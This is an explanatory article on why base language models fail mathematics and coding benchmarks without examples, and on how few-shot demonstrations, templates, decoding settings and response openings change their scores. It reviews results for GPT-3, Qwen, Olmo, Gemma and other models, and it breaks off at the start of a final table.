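# Why base language models fail reasoning tasks without examples, and whether few-shot prompts work as context

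## Base models, prompts and reasoning tests

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of a text. Chat assistants start as base models and are then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Even without this further training, a base model can often solve school mathematics problems if the prompt has the right form. It tends to do badly when given only the question, but much better when a few solved problems come first. Researchers disagree about whether these examples help by teaching the model something or only by making the prompt look like the sort of document in which a worked answer comes next.

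### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, splits numbers inconsistently, treating 940 as one token and 941 as two. At each training step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical parameters) to make the token that did come next more probable. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, as Millière (2023) stresses in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, so nothing in a prompt has a lasting effect on the model.

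To write a response, the model produces one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Call the prompt *x* and the tokens of the response *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The probability of the whole response is then a product, with one factor for each token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36. If the first probability falls to 0.05, the response's probability falls to 0.036, even though the other two are unchanged. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) split this product into the probability of the opening (the first one or two tokens) and the probability of the continuation given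 that opening. A solution can be unlikely overall because its opening is unlikely, even if the model would be very likely to produce the rest once the opening was there.

The chance that the model answers a question correctly is the sum of p(y | x) over all responses y that end in the right answer. That sum can be small because the model makes mistakes in its solutions, or because most of the probability is on text that isn't a solution. A test score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

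### Base models and later training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting web text and following a user's instructions are different objectives. To address this, they developed OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They first trained GPT-3 further on good responses that contractors had written to a large set of prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the first model more likely to produce responses that the second model scored highly.

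This kind of training is called post-training. For mathematics and code, developers can replace the human rankings with a program that checks the final answer. Some also skip the human-written responses and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what the base models in such projects could do before this reinforcement learning.

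Millière uses "base" for a model that has had only next-token training. That distinction was clear in 2020 but is less clear now, because many developers add mid-training, a stage that *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places between pretraining and post-training. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a selected mix of text that often includes question-answer pairs and instructions. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the term is loose. Some laboratories use it for a stage that adds long documents and more languages, others for a stage in which the learning rate falls and the data improve.

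*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in full how the Allen Institute for AI trained an open model family. Pretraining takes up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training another 100 billion. About 8% of the mid-training tokens are "thinking traces", long written-out reasoning that other models generated. Instruction data make up another 6%, and synthetic mathematics about 19%. The team still calls the resulting model Olmo 3 Base. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes much heavier use of such data in a different model family, with about 40% of the mid-training budget going to logic and reasoning and 30% to general chat.

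Some of this material closely resembles the tests. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the mid-training mix of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, includes the problems set aside for training in GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues filtered out text that matched any part of their benchmarks, but they also generated 100 new problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, another standard benchmark.

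The format of the training data matters as well as its content. Ettinger and colleagues removed the special chat markers from their instruction data and joined the messages with two line breaks, so Olmo 3 was trained on many requests followed by a blank line and then a response. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models were similarly trained on questions and answers joined into one text. These are all still conventionally called base models, but findings about GPT-3 may not apply to them because they were trained on far more text in which a solution follows a question.

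### One problem, four prompts

The effect of a prompt is easiest to see on a single problem:

> A library cart holds 48 books. A clerk shelves 15 of them, then adds 2 boxes with 6 books in each. How many books does the cart hold now?

The answer is 45, but many kinds of text could follow the question if it appeared alone. The next line might be problem 2 on a worksheet, four options in an exam, or "45" in an answer key. On a forum, it could be a worked solution or a complaint about people posting their homework. A model that predicts web text well should spread its probability over all of these, and only some of them contain an answer. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, remark that even a human may not understand the format of a task without examples, and that this setting is sometimes "unfairly hard".

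A template can put the label "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. The text then resembles the transcript of a conversation, so the next words should be a reply rather than problem 2 of the worksheet. The reply could still be a lone number or a paragraph of working, and the transcript may well continue with another question from the user. Templates can also describe how the assistant should respond. One that Liu and colleagues test begins by explaining that the assistant thinks about the problem first and then gives the answer.

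Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, put "Q:" before the question and "A: Let's think step by step." after it. The phrase looks like an instruction, but for a base model it is also the first sentence of the answer. In ordinary text, a sentence like that comes before an explanation, so a lone "45" would be an odd continuation. The phrase doesn't settle how the explanation will end, so Kojima and colleagues prompt the model a second time with the question and the generated reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is".

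All three of these are zero-shot prompts, because none contains a solved example. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples, or demonstrations, before the question:

> Problem: A baker has 30 rolls and sells 18. She then bakes 10 more. How many rolls does she have? Solution: She has 30 − 18 = 12 rolls left. 12 + 10 = 22. The answer is 22. Problem: A bus has 4 rows of 5 seats, and 7 seats are empty. How many seats are taken? Solution: 4 rows of 5 seats make 20 seats. 20 − 7 = 13. The answer is 13. Problem: A library cart holds 48 books. A clerk shelves 15 of them, then adds 2 boxes with 6 books in each. How many books does the cart hold now? Solution:

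After the two demonstrations, the most likely continuation is a line or two of arithmetic, then "The answer is" and a number, probably followed by another problem. The demonstrations have narrowed down the subject, style, length and closing phrase.

Worked solutions in a few-shot prompt contain a chain of thought, the term that *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses for intermediate steps written out before the final answer. If each solution is reduced to its last sentence, the model is likely to continue with a number and no working. Both kinds of prompt are few-shot, so the term alone doesn't specify whether the model saw any reasoning. Wei and colleagues compare the two, using eight handwritten demonstrations for most of their arithmetic tests. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as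 many as would fit into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens.

### From text to a score

A model's output also depends on how the tester picks tokens from its probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and in principle gives the same response each time. Kojima and colleagues use this method. It makes the first token matter a lot, because if a bare number is even slightly more likely than the first word of an explanation, the explanation never appears. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are drawn.

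Testers can sample multiple responses to measure how often a model succeeds. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled response is correct; Wang and colleagues estimate it from 32 responses per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A model that gets a problem right one time in ten has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight tries.

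Liu and colleagues report pass@8 because reinforcement learning cannot reinforce correct answers that a model never samples. A large gap between pass@1 and pass@k suggests that the model can produce correct solutions but seldom does. This inference is weaker when answers can be guessed, since random picks on a four-option question reach 90% at *k* = 8.

A program then has to find the answer in the text. Kojima and colleagues take the first number after their second prompt, so "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. For few-shot responses, they look for the words "The answer is" and, if those are missing, search backwards from the end. These rules favour prompts that fix the format in advance. A base model that solves the library problem and then starts writing a new one can be marked wrong if the program picks up the wrong number. Part of any gain from examples may therefore come from making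 answers easier to find rather than from better arithmetic.

Four benchmarks come up again and again in this research:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
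- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems by date of publication and grades a solution by running the code.

### What the examples could be doing

Adding demonstrations *D* to a question x leaves the model's weights unchanged. It changes only what the probability of an answer y is conditioned on, from p(y | x) to p(y | D, x). Nobody disputes that every example "sets a context" in this minimal sense, but researchers disagree about what the model gets from *D* that makes a correct answer more probable.

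Few-shot examples might help a base model only by making the prompt longer. The network then processes more tokens before it answers, and perhaps the extra computation helps whatever the text is about. If so, irrelevant paragraphs of the same length should help about as much as solved problems. The length of the response is a separate matter. Examples with written-out steps make the model write out steps too, but that happens because they show what kind of text comes next.

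A different possibility is task recognition, in which the demonstrations identify a task that the model already learned in training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define it exactly. With *K* demonstrations, each a question *x*ᵢ with its answer *y*ᵢ, pure recognition means that

p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

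On the right-hand side, the model uses what the questions and answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which question. A few film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", are enough to show that the task is judging sentiment, even if some of the labels are wrong. If the model is recognizing the task, other signals, such as a template or a well-chosen opening, should also be able to replace examples, as long as they point to the same kind of text.

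The definition suits classification, which Pan and colleagues study, better than it suits worked solutions. If we swap the solutions to the baker and bus problems, the prompt becomes a document where a question about rolls is answered by counting seats. If the model then does worse on the library problem, it may have needed the correct pairing, or it may be continuing an error-filled document with more errors.

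The stronger claim, task learning, is that the model uses the demonstrations to learn an input-output rule it did not learn in training. Pan and colleagues test this by replacing the natural labels with arbitrary numbers or letters, reassigned to the classes for each prompt. An arithmetic version might use demonstrations whose final answers are all one too high. If the model then answers 46 instead of 45 to the library cart problem, it has learned the rule from the prompt, since no ordinary reading of the problem gives 46.

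Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether their examples taught new tasks or only identified familiar ones, and the term "in-context learning" is still ambiguous. It can mean any improvement that comes from text in the prompt, but *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use it for cases where the model seems to learn a new task. Millière holds that in-context learning is genuine learning even though it does not permanently change the model. Pan and colleagues are more cautious, allowing that a model which appears to learn a new mapping may be matching the pattern to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". A base model has seen so much text that it is rarely certain a rule is new to it. Learning is hardest to tell from recognition in school arithmetic, where mid-training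 may have included thousands of near-copies of the problem in the prompt.

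## How base models score with and without examples

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The oldest measurements are the easiest to interpret, because developers had not yet added a mid-training stage full of worked problems. *Thinking Aloud* (Betz, Richardson and Voigt, 2021) tested GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 predecessor to GPT-3, on small deduction puzzles without giving it any examples. One puzzle states that Jill is green, that anyone green is loud and that anyone loud is guilty, along with an irrelevant rule that anyone empty is innocent. The researchers compared the probabilities GPT-2 assigned to three conclusions (Jill is guilty, is not guilty, is innocent) and counted the most probable one as its answer.

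GPT-2 tended to pick the word that appeared most often in the "then" halves of the rules. This worked when few rules pointed to a wrong answer, but with more than three such rules, GPT-2 did worse than random guessing. Replacing the "if" halves with nonsense left its accuracy unchanged, so it was apparently not following the chain from green to loud to guilty.

Betz and colleagues also put two sample solutions before a puzzle and let GPT-2 write out its own reasoning. The output copied the samples' style, but its logic did not improve much. In a puzzle about someone named Jill, GPT-2 wrote that she is green and then "It follows that Jill is innocent." Adding text that GPT-2 had generated, with or without sample solutions, raised accuracy by up to nine percentage points on the harder puzzles. The gain seems to have come from the extra text repeating the right word, so that it appeared more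 often than the wrong answers.

GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger. Brown and colleagues tested it with no examples, one example, and a larger set. On two-digit addition it scored 76.9%, 99.6% and 100%, and on three-digit addition 34.2%, 65.5% and 80.4%. One solved sum is too little to teach addition, so GPT-3 must already have been able to do most of these problems. On five-digit addition it scored 0.7%, 3.5% and 9.3%. The model mostly lacked this skill, and the examples could not make up for that.

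The best-known figures from this period belong to Kojima and colleagues, who raised a score from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding "Let's think step by step." The test was MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. But the model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. An appendix gives results for the original GPT-3 as well, and they are much lower (all figures are percentages correct):

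| Model | No examples, immediate answer | Eight examples, answers only | No examples, "Let's think step by step" | Eight examples with worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 17.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

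The first column is a harder test than "zero-shot" suggests, because the prompt ended with a phrase such as "The answer is" and the model had to give a number immediately, without showing any working. GPT-3's 3.3% therefore mostly measures mental arithmetic and is weak evidence of what GPT-3 would write if it could continue freely.

The large base model scored more than twice as high with eight worked examples as with the step-by-step phrase. The tuned models depended less on the examples. Text-davinci-002 scored 14 points higher with the examples than with the phrase, while text-davinci-001 scored higher with the phrase. These results are consistent with the idea that tuning had already taught the models to treat a question as something to answer. However, Kojima and colleagues ran each few-shot test only once, and OpenAI had not published the details of how the two tuned models differed.

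Both ways of eliciting steps failed on the smaller model, which reached only 6.3% even with eight worked solutions in the prompt. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter base model from Google, behaved more like the large GPT-3. On GSM8K it scored 12.5% when it answered immediately, 43.0% with the phrase and 56.9% with worked examples.

### Current base models

The gap is still there in 2026, but only in some models. Yandex's Alice AI team published a comparison in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on its new open base model. The team ran several base models on LiveCodeBench, once with a single example that included written-out reasoning and once with no example. These are the shares of problems solved at the first attempt:

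| Base model | One example (%) | No example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B | 50.5 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50.4 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 50.4 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.1 | near zero |

The first three models are tied with one example but more than 25 points apart without it. The team left DeepSeek's model out of the zero-shot table because its scores stayed close to zero in every setting they tried. Yet with five examples it solves 80.7% of MATH-500, and on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam covering many subjects, it is within half a point of Yandex's model.

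The two columns also differ in their decoding settings. The team used greedy decoding for the one-example test, but for the zero-shot test they sampled at temperature 1.0 with a presence penalty of 1.5, which lowers the score of any token the response already contains. The penalty discourages endless repetition, but it could also hurt performance on code, which has to reuse the same names. So the 10-point rise for Yandex's model does not show that the example hurt it, and the 16-point fall for Nemotron does not measure exactly how much the example helped.

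The differences between models are harder to attribute to the settings, since all three models in the zero-shot table used the same ones. Those settings might suit one model better than another, but that seems unlikely to explain why one model's score rose 10 points and another's fell 16. It is even less likely to explain the result for DeepSeek's model, which failed across several settings.

Training is a more plausible cause. Yandex trained its model on 17.5 trillion tokens of general text, then added a stage for reasoning and tool use, and the scores come from the model after that stage. A model recently trained on many problems followed by long solutions is less dependent on an example to show that a solution should come next. Comparing the same model before and after the reasoning stage would be a cleaner test, because the four models in the table also differ in size, data and design.

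The zero-shot results also show how much base models have improved since GPT-3. With 32 attempts per problem and no examples, the Yandex and Qwen models each solved 96.7% of the 2026 AIME problems at least once, and Nemotron solved 90.0%. On LiveCodeBench, Nemotron solved 34.7% of the problems with one attempt and 59.8% with eight, so it could solve many problems that it missed on the first attempt.

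### Gemma with and without tuning

A smaller experiment compares zero-shot and few-shot scores with what the same model achieves after post-training. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, were studying whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They wanted to include the base version of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, so they checked first whether it could do the tasks. They used GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

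| Test | Base, no examples | Base, three worked examples | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50 | 76 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 16 | 70 | 74.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8 | 36 | 57.9 |

Three examples closed about 70% of the gap to the tuned model on GSM8K, about 90% on MMLU and a little over half on BIG-Bench Hard. These shares are rough because the base model answered only 50 questions from each test. Its score of 50% on GSM8K, for example, has a margin of error of about 14 points. The tuned model's scores are based on 879 questions for GSM8K and at least 5,000 for each of the others.

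The most informative result is on MMLU, where the base model scored 16% without examples. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25% on average, but with so few questions it could also score 16%. The same model scored 70% after three examples that did not contain the answers, so it must have known many answers that it had failed to give in a form the scorer accepted.

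Jia and Mu still could not use the base model in their main experiment, which needed responses with at least three numbered steps. Without examples, the base model never wrote such a response. With three examples, it did so on only 22% of the BIG-Bench Hard questions and never on GSM8K or MMLU. A few-shot prompt can therefore make answers far more accurate, as it did here, while rarely producing the required layout.

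### When a bare question works best

Liu and colleagues found that some base models did best when given only the question, without examples or any other added text. To learn which base models were ready for reinforcement learning, they gave 500 questions from the MATH training set to six of them: three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and the very large DeepSeek-V3-Base.

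Each model received the questions in three forms. The first was the question alone. The second was the R1 template, which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. It describes an assistant that thinks before it answers and ends with a marker that opens the reasoning. The third was the Qwen-Math template, which uses the special markers of Alibaba's chat models and includes an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box.

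Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then classified each response as either an attempt to answer the question or a mere continuation of the text, regardless of the answer's quality. This distinction is useful because a wrong solution and a page of unrelated text get the same accuracy score.

The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without one. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered bare questions least often of all the models, which led Liu and colleagues to call it a "nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, answered bare questions 100% of the time, so templates could only lower that rate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored near zero in Yandex's test and looks like a later case of the DeepSeek pattern, though Yandex did not sort the responses by whether they answered the question.

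With the R1 template, DeepSeek-V3-Base produced reasoning, some of it in an odd tone. On a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "*awkward silence* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Liu and colleagues then gave every model its most suitable template and measured pass@8 at several temperatures. All six models found correct solutions within eight attempts often enough to provide a training signal for reinforcement learning. The Qwen2.5 models did best, ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base.

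To see how much the form of the prompt affected accuracy, they ran two of the Qwen models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used greedy decoding and allowed up to 3,000 tokens per response. This time they also included a traditional prompt with four solved examples. AMC is another American school contest, Minerva is a set of quantitative problems, and OlympiadBench consists of olympiad problems. All scores are percentages:

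| Model and prompt | Average | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four examples | 19.7 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen template | 24.2 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, bare question | 33.1 | 16.7 | 43.4 | 61.8 | 15.1 | 28.4 |
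| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, four examples | 23.8 | 3.3 | 22.5 | 61.6 | 10.7 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, R1 template | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen template | 26.5 | 16.7 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, bare question | 38.2 | 20.0 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 |

At least one text version of the paper gives the 7B model's AIME score on bare questions as 0.2, but it must be 20.0. The five scores then add up to 190.8, which matches the printed average of 38.2. With 0.2, the average would be 34.2. A single run also can't score 0.2% on AIME 2024, because the set has only 30 problems and the lowest possible score above zero is 3.3%.

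For the 7B model, removing the four examples raised the average from 23.8% to 38.2%. Liu and colleagues describe this 14.4-point gain as an improvement of about 60%, relative to the lower score. The R1 template had a larger effect, reducing the score of a model that could solve 69% of MATH-500 to zero. The weights were the same in both runs, so the template must have caused the model to produce text that did not end in a correct, readable answer.

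These results are behind Liu and colleagues' suspicion that Alibaba trained the models on joined question-answer texts. Alibaba has said that it included question-answer pairs from its chat models in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining. Write *q* for a question and *o* for its answer. Next-token training on the joined text increases

log p(q, o) = log p(q) + log p(o | q)

The second term is the log-probability of the answer given the question. Fine-tuning a model on good responses, the first stage in making a chat assistant, increases the same quantity. If the hypothesis is right, the Qwen models had already gone through something close to that stage during pretraining. A bare question would then match how the relevant training texts began, and adding a template or examples would make the prompt less like them.

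This fits the results well, but it remains a hypothesis about training data that Alibaba has not released. It also doesn't explain why the Qwen template, which comes from Alibaba's chat models, lowered the 7B model's MATH-500 score by 18 points.

In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) also saw this effect in the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model that does not specialise in mathematics. They gave it bare questions because that "clearly outperforms alternative prompts". The model averaged 70.1% on MATH-500 and 16.8% on AIME 2024. With eight attempts at each AIME problem, it solved 46.9% of the problems at least once.

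Base models from other developers start much lower than Qwen's. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten base models before and after reinforcement learning on about 8,000 problems. Qwen2.5-7B began at 88.2% on GSM8K, while Llama-3.1-8B began at 39.7% and DeepSeek-Math-7B at 28.4%. After training, Qwen reached 91.7%, Llama 79.2% and DeepSeek 78.5%. This narrowing would make sense if the early gap was largely about how the models responded to questions. But 8,000 problems are also enough to teach some mathematics, and Zeng and colleagues argue that the training improved the models' underlying reasoning.

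The same paper reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 63.6% on MATH-500 before training. Liu and colleagues got scores from 0% to 69.0%, depending on the prompt. A published score for a base model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt used.

### How responses go wrong

A low score without examples can have several causes. The appendix to Kojima and colleagues' paper has outputs from a range of older models, most of them base models, on two word problems, each followed by "Let's think step by step." In the first, Adam buys two boxes of chocolate candy and five boxes of caramel candy, with four pieces in each box, so the answer is 28 pieces. In the second, Megan bakes 68 cupcakes, her brother eats 32, and she packs the rest in sixes, so the answer is 6 packages.

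Some models continue the question instead of answering it, which is a reasonable guess about how a web page might continue but scores nothing as an answer. The smallest GPT-3 repeated the candy problem as items 1 to 4 of a list. In experiments by Betz and colleagues, GPT-2 was asked which conclusion followed from a puzzle and told to explain. It wrote "5.2.3: What is the difference between innocent and guilty?", as if the puzzle were a textbook exercise and the next section had begun.

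Other models answer without writing any steps. Given the cupcake problem, T0 wrote only "12". T0 is instruction-tuned, so this sample illustrates the failure but not how often it happens in base models. The first column of the GPT-3 table is better evidence of how much answering immediately lowers base models' accuracy, because the prompt there forced an immediate number and the largest model got 3.3%. When the prompt doesn't force an immediate answer, whether a base model writes out steps depends largely on how its response begins.

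A model may also start well and then fail to stop. GPT-Neo, an open base model with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote that Megan put the cupcakes in a box and the box in the freezer. At step 5 it wrote that she took the box out of the freezer, and it repeated this at every step until it reached the length limit. GPT-J, which is about twice as large, wrote "Step 1: Step 2: Step 3:" up to 25, with no text between the labels. Zeng and colleagues found that newer base models also often failed to stop when they should have. They tracked the share of responses that hit the length limit, because responses cut off there rarely contain a usable answer.

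Sometimes a base model reaches the correct answer but gets no credit because it doesn't state it in a form the scorer can extract. OPT, a base model from Meta with 13 billion parameters, correctly answered that "Megan can make 6 packages of cupcakes". When Kojima and colleagues used a second prompt to ask for the number alone, OPT produced nothing and got no credit. Its working was wrong, since it divided 68 by 6 to get 17, and 17 by 32 to get 6, but a sound solution would also have received no credit without the final number. Zeng and colleagues found that many base models could not reliably put their final answer in a box, and that penalising them for this during training held back their accuracy.

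The last kind of failure is a true reasoning error. On the candy problem, the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters worked out the chocolate, then the caramel, then the total, but it calculated the chocolate as 4 × 4 = 16 and the caramel as 5 × 5 = 25, and answered 41. It had recognised the task and used the right format, and the scorer could read its answer. The 175-billion-parameter version instead multiplied seven boxes by four and got 28.

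Examples can plausibly fix the first four failures without teaching the model any mathematics, since they show that an answer comes next, that it has steps, where it ends and how it states the result. Reasoning errors are harder to fix with examples. The results above seem to include both kinds of failure. Eight worked examples took the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 only to 6.3%, which suggests that it mostly lacked the skill. One example took DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base from near zero to 38.1% on programming-contest problems. One example cannot teach a model to program, so the model must already have had most of the ability.

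Kojima and colleagues also sorted wrong answers by hand, though only for the tuned text-davinci-002. They looked at 50 wrong MultiArith answers that followed the step-by-step phrase, and at all 42 that followed worked examples. There were far fewer errors in total with the examples. A miscellaneous group, which included restating the question without solving it and running out of space, made up 20% of the errors with the phrase alone and 2.4% with examples. Pure miscalculations rose from 8% of errors with the phrase alone to 26% with examples.

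### Multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice test can rule out several of these failures, because the model doesn't have to write anything. The tester can just compare the probabilities that it assigns to the options. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared two ways of doing this in 22 models, half of them base models. In the symbol format, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model's answer is the most probable letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester scores the text of each option as a continuation. For an option *a* made up of *n* tokens, the score is

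(1/n) × [log p(a₁ | q) + log p(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)]

Dividing by *n* keeps long options from scoring lower just because they are long. In this format the options never appear together in the prompt, which makes a question such as "Which of these is a renewable energy source?" harder.

Without examples, scores depended heavily on the answer format. The 22 models averaged 77.8% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when they chose letters, and 41.5% when the tester scored the option texts. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, letters did worse, averaging 34.4% compared with 70.8% for texts.

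HellaSwag shows that a zero-shot score can understate what a model can do. The base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.2% when choosing letters, no better than chance with four options. On the same questions, it scored 78.5% when Lee and colleagues compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer texts. It could usually identify the right continuation but not match it to its letter. The letter score rose to 50.9% with one example and 56.5% with two. With ten it was 53.8%, still far below the 78.5% the model scored without examples in the other format.

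Examples can also lower a score. Llama-3.2-1B, a base model with about 1 billion parameters, did much worse at choosing letters on ARC-Challenge once the prompt contained examples, while its score on the option texts ended slightly higher:

| Format | No examples (%) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a letter | 44.3 | 35.0 | 35.6 | 34.4 | 32.5 |
| Scoring the option texts | 35.5 | 34.9 | 35.8 | 37.3 | 38.2 |

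The few-shot figures are averages over five random draws of examples, and the test has 1,172 questions, so a fall of 12 points is too large to be noise. About nine of those points were lost with the first example. The scores in the second row did not fall, so the model had not lost its knowledge of science. Perhaps it gave too much weight to the letters in the examples and too little to the question, but the scores alone can't confirm that.

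Ten examples also cut the letter score on the easier questions of ARC-Easy, from 67.4% to 37.9%. On ARC-Challenge, scores were much more stable for related models that were larger or instruction-tuned. Llama-3.1-8B went from 79.4% to 80.3% with ten examples. The instruction-tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter model dropped four points with the first example but recovered by the tenth, going from 54.6% with no examples to 54.5% with ten.

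## How the first words of a response decide whether the model reasons

Kojima and colleagues got GPT-3 to produce worked solutions by writing the first sentence of its answer. Newer base models need less than a sentence. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that starting a response with two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. The first token was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was "Okay".

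### Openings and continuations

For a prompt *x*, the probability of a response is the probability of its opening *c* times the probability of the continuation *y* given that opening:

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Wang and colleagues studied the second factor on its own by prefilling, or supplying the opening of the response and letting the model continue. They kept the weights and the prompt the same, and the opening contained no examples or instructions.

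The idea came from a pattern in ordinary responses. The researchers gave Olmo-3-7B each MATH-500 problem four times, with a zero-shot prompt that ends by reminding the model to write its answer after "Answer:". The prompt lacks a final full stop, so most responses began by adding one, followed by either a blank line or a single line break:

| Response begins with | Share of responses (%) | Correct (%) |
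|---|---|---|
| Full stop and blank line | 29 | 71.6 |
| Full stop and single line break | 56 | 24.8 |
| Anything else | 15 | 45.6 |

On the 340 problems where the model used a blank line in some responses and a single line break in others, responses with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others. Because this compares responses to the same problems, it suggests that the gap isn't just a result of easy problems leading to more blank lines.

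The difference lies in the next word. After a blank line, 95% of responses continued with "Okay". After a single line break, the most common next words were "Answer" and "Problem", and responses that continued with them were correct only 14% and 1% of the time, respectively. In one problem, 834 students take music, which is two-thirds of the school, and the model has to find the total number of students. When the researchers supplied "Answer" as the opening word, the model wrote 1002 and stopped. When they supplied "Okay", it wrote 335 tokens of working and reached the correct total, 1251.

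### Finding an opening without an answer key

Wang and colleagues searched for good openings in two stages. They first used beam search, which extends the most probable partial texts one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of them, in this case 40. They selected the 20 openings of one or two tokens that had the highest average probability across 100 training problems from MATH.

They then sampled 16 responses to each of 30 problems with each opening and measured how far the final answers agreed. If a fraction p(a) of the responses give the answer *a*, the entropy of the answers is

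H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

The entropy is 0 if all 16 responses agree, 1 if they split evenly between two answers, and 4 if they are all different. Without using the correct answers, the researchers chose the opening with the lowest average entropy, assuming that correct solutions reach the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. Responses with no answer count as agreeing with one another, so the search rejects any opening that raises the share of missing answers by more than 10 percentage points.

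The method worked well on Olmo-3-7B. When the researchers measured the true accuracy of 500 openings, the one they had selected came eighth, 1.1 points below the best. For Qwen3-14B, the search selected "Alright" and a comma. Each model then kept its opening, or cue, for every test. The table compares these results with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning (RL). HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and all figures are percentages solved in a single attempt:

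| Test | Olmo-3-7B, no cue | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B, no cue | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
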